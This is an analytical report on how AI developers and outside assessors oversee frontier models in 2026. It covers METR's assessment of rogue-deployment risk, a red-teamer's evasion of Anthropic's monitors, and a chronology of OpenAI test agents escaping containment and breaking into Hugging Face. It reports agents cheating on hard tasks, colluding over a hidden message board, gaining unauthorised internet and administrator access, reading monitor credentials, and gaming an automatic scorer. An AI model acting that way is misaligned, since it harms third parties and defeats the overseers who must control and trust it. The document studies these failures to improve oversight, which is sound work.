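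Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, and it both sets the thresholds and measures against them. Its policy set a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. In April 2026 the company clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, and said that the substance had not changed. That may well be true, and the distinction is sensible. But the median answer in the February survey was that Opus 4.6 had doubled productivity, so the model would arguably have already crossed the threshold on the reading that Anthropic ruled out.

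Self-interest does not explain everything, though. Mowshowitz found the August report moderately reassuring because he had expected mistakes at least as bad as these and had not expected Anthropic to publish them all. An outsider who marks a company down for such admissions would repeat the error of judging a hospital less safe because its staff report incidents openly.

### Testing whether decision-makers understand the argument

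The person who approves a model may not understand a long report on it, even if the report is sound. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that this is becoming more likely because developers decide under time pressure and AI can now write documents that seem coherent. They propose two additions to a safety case.

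The first addition is a written basis for understanding. It must show that the argument is coherent, rests on facts, and either agrees with outside sources or explains why it does not. It must also list the argument's "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are untrue but may be true enough for the purpose. The second addition is a personal statement in which the decision-maker claims to understand the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and the way the organisation has framed that decision. For each, the decision-maker must show an ability to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not understand and whether it matters.

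Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented robot manufacturer that wants an AI agent to write its code, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that looking for weak simplifications led them to change the system's design as well as the argument for it. But they played the roles themselves, and nobody took the tests they devised for the decision-maker. The trials therefore show that people can fill in the documents, but not that the tests can distinguish someone who understands a safety argument from someone who has rehearsed it.

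Anthropic's reports are a harder test. The written basis would probably have exposed much of what METR found in February. Using AI research as a proxy for every other field is a simplification that somebody should have had to defend. A survey whose lowest answer is "below 50 per cent" is also a poor factual basis for "very low".

The personal test might have helped reveal the missing filters. An executive asked to predict how many warnings the contractors' conversations produced each month would have expected some, and anyone who checked would have found none recorded. The test would have been less useful for the three break-ins, because a decision-maker can understand an argument perfectly without knowing about contrary evidence in logs that nobody has read.

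Testing decision-makers would also take time. Anthropic now reviews a new model before staff start using it, mostly through discussions among key people, and says this review has to be much shorter than its full assessment. With four subjects and five abilities, there would be twenty things to test for each decision-maker. A company in a hurry could reduce the testing to filling in a form, and it would be assessing its own executives.

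## METR's 2026 assessment of four developers

While METR was reviewing Anthropic's February report, it was also trying out a broader assessment with four companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents working inside these companies could set themselves running without anyone's knowledge, and how hard it would then be to find them and shut them down.

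### Why METR assessed companies

Outside evaluators usually test a single model around the time of its public release. These tests can measure what the model can do and, less reliably, what it tends to do. They can't show how far it would get inside the company that built it, because that depends on the permissions staff give it and what monitoring is in place. For this reason, 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a commentary by the podcast host Rob Wiblin, argues that testing models alone misses a third of the problem. Tests at release also come months after staff start using some models, and they leave out models that the company never releases.

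Entity-based assessment, which examines a whole company over a period, is meant to deal with both difficulties. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set out the plan the previous November. METR would periodically assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company "as an entity", then combine the results into public reports on the industry. It would schedule the assessments by calendar rather than by the companies' release dates.

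Anthropic staff began using Claude Mythos Preview during METR's four-week assessment. METR's review of the February report didn't cover that model, but the new assessment was meant to cover each company's most capable internal model at the time. 80,000 Hours notes that METR didn't say whether it tested Mythos Preview.

Assessing developers on a fixed schedule also has a weakness, because the verdict covers only one month and METR published it two months after that month ended.

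### How the pilot worked

Each company gave METR access to its best internal model or models and their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the assessors used six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to finding a way to mimic sunlight.

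METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

Some of the most detailed evidence came from METR researcher David Rein, who spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. A member of Anthropic's staff had arranged this separately, and the other three companies had no such visitor. METR therefore knew much more about how well monitoring withstood a determined attack at Anthropic than at the other companies, and Wiblin warns against concluding that Anthropic was unusually vulnerable.

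### Means, motive and opportunity

METR defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question of whether one could happen into means, motive and opportunity, and sorted six key facts under these headings. Means are the harmful actions that agents are capable of, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed given the company's safeguards.

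On means, the agents' abilities were very uneven. Where a computer can easily check progress, as in finding security flaws or making code run faster, they finished projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In one benchmark, they had to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code, and they produced versions that would take a person weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours describes a trial in which Claude Opus 4.7 was given four days, internet access and $5,000, was told to make as much money as possible, and made nothing in four runs.

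The evidence on motive came largely from cases of cheating. Given a hard task, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish it or to look as if they had. Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at one programming task once METR had made it hard enough. Cheating becomes this common only when a task is very hard or impossible, and the companies' own reports give much lower rates, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday work. In another case, METR told Opus 4.6 to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that turned out to have no credit left. Opus 4.6 noted that the scorer would check only its output, then went online and found a free model to use instead.

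An agent that behaves like this might take extra computing power for the same reason, to get its task done. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. This is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed such steps. Anthropic later found three previously unnoticed break-ins in its old test records, although none was an attempt to gain power.

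METR also collected incidents in which agents knowingly went against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports 44 of them. They came from published reports, private disclosures by the companies and METR's own tests. METR plotted them by how far the agent had overstepped its limits and how much it had done to hide this. Like any set of reported incidents, they show that such behaviour happens, but not how often. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour.

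On opportunity, real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. Rein, playing a hostile model, got past Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, though monitors that could also read his working notes would have caught him almost at once. The models relied on similar written reasoning for hard tasks, so a monitor that reads it has a good chance of spotting a plan. Rein estimated that a misaligned model taking many harmful actions would last a few days, or weeks at most, before being caught. Staff could then undo most of what it had done.

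### The verdict

METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they did not have the means to make these deployments highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The two conclusions need different amounts of support. A small deployment requires all three elements, so METR had to find each of them plausible. To rule out a robust deployment, METR only had to show that one element was missing, because the chance of having all three can't be higher than the chance of having the least likely one. The second conclusion would have stood even if METR had been quite wrong about the agents' motives, which is an advantage of a partial model built from necessary conditions.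 By contrast, in the pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's staff found none of their three main arguments strong enough to use alone.

The reassuring conclusion, however, depends on the agents' limited capabilities, which every developer is trying to improve. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months. Means, motive and opportunity can also change together. Training that rewards an agent for appearing to finish harder tasks may make it both more capable and more inclined to cheat, and staff tend to give a more capable agent wider permissions. An assessor who updated only the estimate of means, and kept the March estimates of motive and opportunity, would probably underestimate the risk.

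"Plausibly" does not specify a probability, and a company deciding how much to spend on better monitoring would want to know whether it meant one chance in three or one in fifty.

### Which organisational facts counted

METR's assessment considers the company's own practices at several points, mostly under opportunity, while a test of a model alone hardly considers them. Tech companies commonly let an agent inherit all the permissions of the employee using it, so a decision made for convenience also determines what a misbehaving agent could reach. 80,000 Hours adds that Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve any access to model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule but might not yet have had it by May, and there was no public sign of one at Meta. The companies also told METR that they had not deliberately trained their models'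 reasoning to look legible. METR relied on that statement when it judged that monitors could learn something from the reasoning.

METR's verdict doesn't depend on who may stop a run or how quickly a warning reaches that person. METR stated what agents could do against a company that was already investigating or had made a shutdown a high priority. It didn't state that any of the four companies would reach that point in time. In the invented case of the ticket left for Thursday's batch, there would have been no active investigation until Thursday.

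The assessment is too reassuring without the condition that the company makes shutting down a rogue deployment a high priority. A slow or divided company gives the deployment longer to spread, and one that is reluctant to interrupt its research may not make the shutdown a high priority. Wiblin includes the condition when he says that hiding would be difficult as long as the company cares and is paying attention. Finding out whether a company meets this condition would take different evidence, such as how long staff took to respond to past alerts and what happened to the last person who halted a run.

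### What the terms of access did to the evidence

Each company could leave the pilot for any reason, without public notice, until it approved the use of its non-public information, which METR calls the option to exit silently. METR wrote the private reports before the companies gave that approval, so a company could read METR's findings before deciding whether to leave.

In an invented example, twenty companies join such an exercise. Ten receive a reassuring private report and ten an alarming one. One of the reassured companies and five of the alarmed ones then leave. The public report covers the remaining fourteen, of which five, or 36 per cent, have alarming findings, compared with 50 per cent of the original twenty. Readers would get too favourable a picture of the industry even if every sentence in the report were accurate.

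When companies can leave silently, readers also lose the evidence that departures would provide. In this example a company is five times as likely to leave after an alarming report as after a reassuring one. If exits were public, a reader who started at even odds would put the chance that a departing company had received an alarming report at five in six. When exits are silent, readers can't distinguish a company that left from one that declined to join or that METR never asked. The Decoder, for instance, names Amazon among the companies with which METR has run pilot projects on risk assessment, but Amazon isn't one of the four in the report. The work with Amazon may well have been separate, and under the pilot's terms outsiders can't tell.

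The bias from silent exits affects METR's reassuring conclusion about large rogue deployments more than its finding that small ones were plausible. Companies had little reason to want that finding published, yet four of them stayed in, so silent exits are unlikely to have exaggerated it. But a company whose agents could have hidden a large deployment would have had the strongest reason to leave. This matters less because METR found poor judgement and poor stealth in agents generally, including public models, and a fifth company's agents would probably have had the same faults.

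The companies that stayed could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that this judgement was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. Readers therefore have METR's assurance that the redactions don't undermine its conclusions, but less evidence to judge this for themselves. Anonymity also makes it unclear whether two unattributed weaknesses belong to one company or two. This matters because an industry in which every company has one weak monitor is in a different position from an industry in which one company has several.

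METR also acknowledges that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this influenced both its offer of a silent exit and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is reasonable, but it biases the assessment in the companies' favour if flattering claims aren't held to the same standard. Avoiding comparisons also means that readers can't learn from the assessment which of the four companies monitors its agents best.

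Money is a smaller part of the problem. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for this work, although companies have given it access to models and free use of them. A company that dislikes a report can withdraw that access next time.

### METR's case for the pilot

METR stands by its conclusions and calls the exercise an excellent step towards a model that others could repeat. Its best argument is that no company had the right to approve the pilot's industry-wide report. Under earlier arrangements, METR had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for review and approval, and Anthropic could have blocked METR's review of the February risk report. In the pilot, a company could withhold its own facts, but once it had approved their use, it couldn't stop METR from drawing an unwelcome conclusion from them.

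METR says that the companies also gave it more direct access to non-public information than in any of its earlier evaluations. In its 2026 progress report, it adds that this access let it put an upper limit on its estimate of the risk without the caveats its previous projects had needed. METR wrote the report partly for its donors, which may explain why it also calls the assessment the most rigorous of its kind. But the claim about caveats is plausible, since assessing one released model never establishes what else the company is running.

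Whether the silent exit helped readers overall depends on whether the companies would have joined without it. If two of the four would have refused, readers gained more from having those two included than they lost through the bias. METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and that future assessments should have clearer rules about what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

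### The planned repeat

METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026, but no second report on the four companies had appeared by early December. In late November, METR's list of completed exercises included only one after the pilot. It ran from August to October and covered only Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the result, which frustrated critics who already doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

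The terms had improved in some respects. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a wider agreement from October, which gives six METR employees roughly the same access to Anthropic's systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

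*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was still covered by an older agreement that gave Anthropic a veto, five days after the company announced the new one. The reviewers had only the risk report to work from.

METR has also proposed that developers allow private interviews with their staff, which would be the most direct way to learn who can stop a run and whether anyone has. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November. Each of these arrangements covers only one company, so they don't replace a survey of the industry. But Anthropic and OpenAI announced theirs publicly, so neither could now drop out as quietly as companies could from the pilot.

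## OpenAI's decisions before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

Two months earlier, METR had concluded that agents could not keep a rogue deployment going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble in May, June and early July, and each time the tests continued or soon resumed.

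### The record of decisions

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives a detailed chronology of what the agents did and a much shorter one of what staff did about it.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission and left messages for one another | An internal team noticed both |
| 27 June | A security monitor raised an alarm about agents scanning the research network | On-call staff traced the scans to a hacking test whose agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that stopping the run was not required |
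| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity brought down a shared software store | Responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in, took the store offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | Staff resumed the hacking tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI records no response |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
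| 19 July | A monitor raised an alarm about unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | | Staff linked their agents to the intrusion |

On 10 August The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that staff had failed to notice the agents' collusion for weeks. The technical report later revealed that one team had noticed some of it in May and that on-call staff had described it correctly in June. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, led with these missed warnings. Readers of OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), could easily have overlooked the June warning, because its timeline goes straight from 26 June to 4 July.

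### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who criticised both normal accident theory and high reliability theory, developed an alternative called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, an accident is a failure of control. A controller, which may be a person or a machine, gives commands to a process based on feedback and a model of the process's current state. If that model is wrong, the controller can cause an accident even though nothing has broken. For example, a thermostat in a cold draught will keep heating a room that is already too hot.

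Controllers also form layers. At a developer, on-call engineers control a test run, and managers control the engineers through rules, staffing and priorities. Control can fail in four ways at any layer: the controller omits a necessary command, gives a harmful one, gives the right one at the wrong time, or ends a command too soon or too late. The analyst then asks why the choice seemed reasonable to the person who made it.

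OpenAI's safety limit was that these agents should not reach the open internet or one another. OpenAI published enough to fill in part of each control loop, although it did not organise its report around them.

**26 May.** Somebody needed to stop or report the activity. OpenAI does not say which team noticed it, whether that team could stop a run, or whom it told. According to OpenAI, people did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access meant for containment. The team had seen one agent using the board but had not seen the trend across the whole training run. OpenAI searched its old records only after the incident, and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during training.

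On 27 June, the on-call staff had a largely accurate picture, since they knew that agents were using the software store both to exchange messages and to move through the network. OpenAI does not say why they still judged that the run could continue. Tracing the alarm to a hacking test may have reassured them, because agents told to hack would be expected to scan a network. They may not have known that agents had reached the internet a month earlier. They probably did not know that agents had taken administrator control of the store the previous day, since OpenAI attributes that discovery to its later investigation. OpenAI writes that they "advised" against stopping, but does not say who received the advice or could have rejected it.

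**5–7 July.** The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents now had the power to act. They believed they were dealing with a compromised piece of software. Their staff closed the known way in, withdrew the shared credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw. The rebuilt store was online about five and a half hours after responders opened a security incident, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. But the leaders did not know about the message board, which on-call staff had identified eight days earlier. Responders had preserved the old store's files, which included the agents' messages. OpenAI does not say whether anyone read the messages before the restart, who approved the restart or what evidence that person required.

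The warning in the invented Monday ticket case failed in the same way. The people who decided whether to resume did not understand the problem, although people elsewhere in the company did.

On 19–20 July, staff gave the right command this time, but late. Between the alarm and the first attempts to stop the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitor. An agent with those credentials might be able to interfere with the feedback its controllers depend on. OpenAI has since begun building a tool that can halt every run of a given test, which suggests that staff had no quick way to do so in July. Staff also misunderstood the company's role in the incident. On 17 July they were asking whether OpenAI was a victim, and they confirmed the connection only when Hugging Face recognised credentials that OpenAI had found among its agents' files.

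Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the tests, who were probably best placed to tell intended behaviour from unintended.

### Why the tests continued

OpenAI's explanation is that the event was unfamiliar. It writes that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident and may need several specialist teams. This accounts well for early July, when responders treated a break-in by agents as a software flaw, but less well for June, when on-call staff recognised what the agents were doing. METR's May report, in which OpenAI took part, had also listed escapes from test environments. In a September letter to the company, US senator Blumenthal (2026) cites an OpenAI staff member who told Time that related incidents had been "happening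 for a while". The behaviour was therefore probably new to the people who answered security alarms, but not to the company. Unfamiliarity also makes OpenAI look less at fault, so this explanation deserves less weight than an admission would.

If related incidents were common, staff may instead have grown used to them, as NASA's managers did to damaged tiles. OpenAI describes cheating in tests as a common problem. An engineer who has traced ten strange alarms to cheating agents will expect the eleventh to have the same cause. If this explanation is right, there should have been a series of earlier alarms that staff investigated and closed without stopping anything. Blumenthal asked OpenAI for a list of all incidents in which its agents had escaped, and a full answer would help test this explanation.

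Unclear authority may also have contributed. OpenAI has promised to clarify who can pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart after an incident, but this is only weak evidence, because almost any company would promise the same after such an embarrassment, whether or not authority had been unclear. Somebody considered stopping the run on 27 June, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, that nobody realised stopping was an option. Unclear authority more plausibly explains why the June findings never reached the leaders who needed them in July.

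The evidence for schedule pressure is weaker. Staff restored the software store within hours and restarted the tests the next day. METR published its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in, on 26 June, so OpenAI was presumably preparing a release. In its first statement on the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity", so there was a trade-off between containment and speed. None of this shows that anyone kept a test running to meet a deadline. A manager's message demanding results by a certain date would be strong evidence, but OpenAI wrote the report itself, so the absence of such a message does little to rule out schedule pressure.

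Another possible explanation, which OpenAI does not discuss, is that fewer specialists were on duty. By OpenAI's dates, the alarms of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends, the second during the Independence Day holiday. But staff did stop the tests on Sunday 19 July, so weekend staffing cannot be the whole explanation.

Several of these causes could have contributed. The internal ticket from 27 June would help to show which ones did, if it records how serious staff thought the alarm was, what similar alarms they compared it with and who saw their advice.

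### What OpenAI's remedies would have changed

OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is less impressive given that staff had already received an alarm two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI also tuned the monitors it used in its investigation to recognise the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. If the current monitors share that tuning, their ability to catch this incident is weak evidence that they would catch a different one.

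A new rule for responders addresses the June decision more directly. OpenAI now expects the teams on duty to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas before the *Challenger* launch it fell on those who wanted to stop. Staff knew on 27 June that the alarm was genuine, so the rule would have required a pause if somebody had classed the alarm as severe. OpenAI was still working out the severity classes in August, and if a scan from a hacking test falls into a lower class, staff could make the same decision again.

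### What the outside investigators could ask

OpenAI published its account of the incident on the same day as an outside one, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They worked at OpenAI's premises for six days, analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no fee, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

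OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, which includes both the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July. But the seven agreed questions were about the agents and the test: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether the test contributed. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

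The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was also outside their remit. Everything in the two reports about what staff decided therefore comes from OpenAI alone. Several questions remain open after both:

- Which team noticed the agents in late May, and whom did it tell?
- Who received the advice of 27 June, and could that person have overruled it?
- Who approved the restart on 7 July, and on what evidence?
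- Did OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, or the board committee that oversees safety, hear about any of this before 19 July?
- Was anyone waiting for the test results in order to release a model?

In August OpenAI said it was still reviewing the "process and operating practices" that had shaped its response, so its account of the decisions was provisional. METR and Redwood each later sent an employee to attack OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks, and METR reported in October that the two had found several new vulnerabilities. That work tested the monitoring system but did not show how staff respond to its alarms.

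Public officials may learn more, because some can demand documents. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August and that other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve its files. Senator Josh Hawley has also opened an investigation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*.

The known extent of the agents' activity has also grown. Two weeks after OpenAI's report came out, Nolan (2026) reported the additional sites in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. An assessor should treat the August chronology as a minimum.

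### The dispute over the terms

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published what it thought a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder, the requirements included the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. METR expected such an investigation to take weeks or months, but said a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

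The investigators could not run the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Because they had little time, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and that they could not rule out that it had lied.

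OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their text. It limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had more than a hundred. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they mark.

Blumenthal accused OpenAI of "taking steps to limit independent accountability" and asked whether it had withheld information from the investigators. Common Dreams quotes two policy experts, Arnold and Llerena, who complained that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion, and no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to examine it.

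METR and Redwood defend the exercise as an "excellent precedent". OpenAI let outsiders in while its own investigation was still under way. They had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After receiving a far more complete set on the third visit, they substantially revised their report. They admit that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

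Wijk and colleagues' best defence is their correction of OpenAI's story. In July OpenAI had said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of starting their message board. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. OpenAI's first account was partly wrong even though it had no obvious reason to mislead anyone about this. Nobody has similarly checked its account of its own staff's decisions, about which it has much more reason to be defensive.

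Better access on METR's terms would not have completely filled that gap, because METR's July proposal was mostly about the agents' motives and how training had produced them. An investigation of the organisation would also need access to the tickets, the duty rosters and the people who received the warnings.

### What earlier assessments had anticipated

METR's May report anticipated much of what happened, including agents cheating on hard tasks and the possibility of small rogue deployments. METR also expected such deployments to become harder to stop within months, and in July agents regained internet access within about a day of the restart. The incident doesn't match the report exactly, because OpenAI's staff had launched these agents themselves. However, the staff had not permitted the collaboration of about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack.

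The incident provides little evidence about METR's claim that agents could not hide a large deployment from an active investigation. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents that tampered with their records were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The weak point was METR's condition that the company make a shutdown a high priority, since OpenAI's staff investigated in June, found the activity and let it continue.

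METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out on the day that agents took control of the software store, covered a model that played only a minor part in the attack. The model that drove the attack was never meant for release. This supports the case for assessing whole companies and not only single models, though METR's company-wide assessment had also ended too early, in March, before OpenAI began the relevant training.

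The Future of Life Institute gave a relevant warning when it criticised OpenAI for using models internally before outside testing was complete, although it also ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. The Institute stopped collecting evidence about a week after the OpenAI team noticed the disallowed internet access. No outside grader could have known about that access.

SaferAI's culture scores seem to have been of little use for predicting whether a company's agents would escape, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. OpenAI scored low and Anthropic much higher, but Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during tests, as had Meta's. The scores might be more useful for predicting how quickly staff respond, but nobody has published comparable response times.

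OpenAI's written procedures would have reassured a grader. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes an incident response plan with standard triage, a route for employees to escalate concerns, and teams to contain the problem. OpenAI does not say whether anyone used this plan in June. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal models only "in some cases", so a reader could have asked before the incident whether it covered a research model under test.

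### Judging the decisions without the outcome

The staff on duty on 27 June did not know which alarm would matter, as readers of the chronology now do, and OpenAI has not published how many similar alarms they handled that month. Suppose, with invented figures, that one such alarm in a hundred leads to serious harm if staff let the test run, and that a message board among the agents is ten times as likely in those cases as in the others. If staff saw a message board and let the run continue, the probability of serious harm would be about 9 per cent (odds of 10 to 99), so a bad outcome would not prove that they had reasoned badly.

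They could still have made the wrong choice. On the same figures, a pause is worthwhile whenever the harm would be more than about eleven times as bad as the pause. Interrupting a test usually causes some delay and wastes some computing time, while the agents in this test had hacking skills and reduced safeguards.

The restart on 7 July is easier to criticise based on what staff knew at the time. They had just found that somebody had taken control of a system inside the test environment, and they had closed the routes they knew about. Before restarting, they could have asked how the intruder had got in, what the agents had been doing for the previous week, and whether the agents might find another route. The on-call staff from 27 June could have told them part of what the agents had been doing.

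## Staff testimony from OpenAI in autumn 2026

Until autumn 2026, nearly everything the public knew about the decisions OpenAI's staff made before the Hugging Face break-in came from the company itself. That autumn, current and former employees began giving their own accounts. They described emailed warnings about the monitoring of tests, the pressure of constant launches, and the dismissal of three safety researchers. Each account mixes what the witness saw with what the witness concluded, and someone who reports events accurately can still draw the wrong conclusions from them.

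### The emailed warnings

On 29 September The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives by email about the monitoring of tests. If the report is accurate, a warning reached people with the power to act on it. That wouldn't show that the monitoring was inadequate, as the employees judged it to be, or that the executives ignored the warning.

Emails are better evidence than memories because they carry a date and a list of recipients. A specific warning from before 27 June, when on-call staff advised letting a test continue, would make the case look more like *Challenger*, where the engineers delivered their warning but were overruled. It would also weaken OpenAI's explanation that such behaviour was unfamiliar and hard to classify. A warning from August would only show that two people had drawn the same lesson as everybody else. A general complaint that monitoring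 needed more staff would be weak evidence whatever its date, since people in most security teams probably write such complaints.

The complete email threads, including any replies, could settle much of this. It matters whether an executive answered the same day and assigned an engineer to the problem, or never answered. It would also help to know whether the two employees wrote independently or agreed beforehand to complain.

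### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at the start of October and explained why in The Atlantic, under the headline "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care.

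Two of Robinson's claims come from direct experience. As far as he knows, he never met a colleague who had worked on keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, or on preventing financial collapses. He also writes that constant launches at OpenAI left him and his colleagues hardly any time to consider larger changes to how the company worked, let alone make them. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) points out that Robinson wrote safety documentation and was not a programmer. That would seriously limit any testimony from him about the quality of the monitoring software, but he was in charge of the launch reports and should know how rushed they were.

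The incidents in the essay are a different kind of evidence. Robinson cites the Hugging Face break-in and a later case in which a model in training got round the limits on its internet access. A monitor alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically. He also mentions safeguards that Anthropic had switched off by mistake. The companies had already disclosed all of this, so his retelling adds no new evidence.

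He concludes from this that the culture is at fault and that developers should run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. The diagnosis is plausible, but NASA's record casts some doubt on the remedy. NASA employed many people with long experience of dangerous machinery and still lost two shuttles, partly because of schedule pressure. Hiring safety engineers from aviation would probably do little good at a company that gave them no time to work.

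Robinson also wants new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying on The Ezra Klein Show that "we don't know how" to make AI share human aims. This limits the comparison with nuclear plants, whose designers understand the physics of a reactor. Mowshowitz admires the essay, but thinks the culture Robinson asks for would have suited the models of six months earlier.

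Other insiders disagreed about the essay. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, said the core of the criticism was correct. He also said Robinson had not arrived with fixed views about AI wiping out humanity. That makes the resignation more informative, because someone who already expected a catastrophe might leave even a careful company. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, regretted helping to spread the term "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear, because he thought it had given people a licence to be sloppy. A current employee who posts as "roon" replied that the approach had been a great success, and that if further scaling is too dangerous, the company will have learned this through iterative deployment. Both critics had left OpenAI and the defender still worked there, but one would expect that pattern whichever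 side was right.

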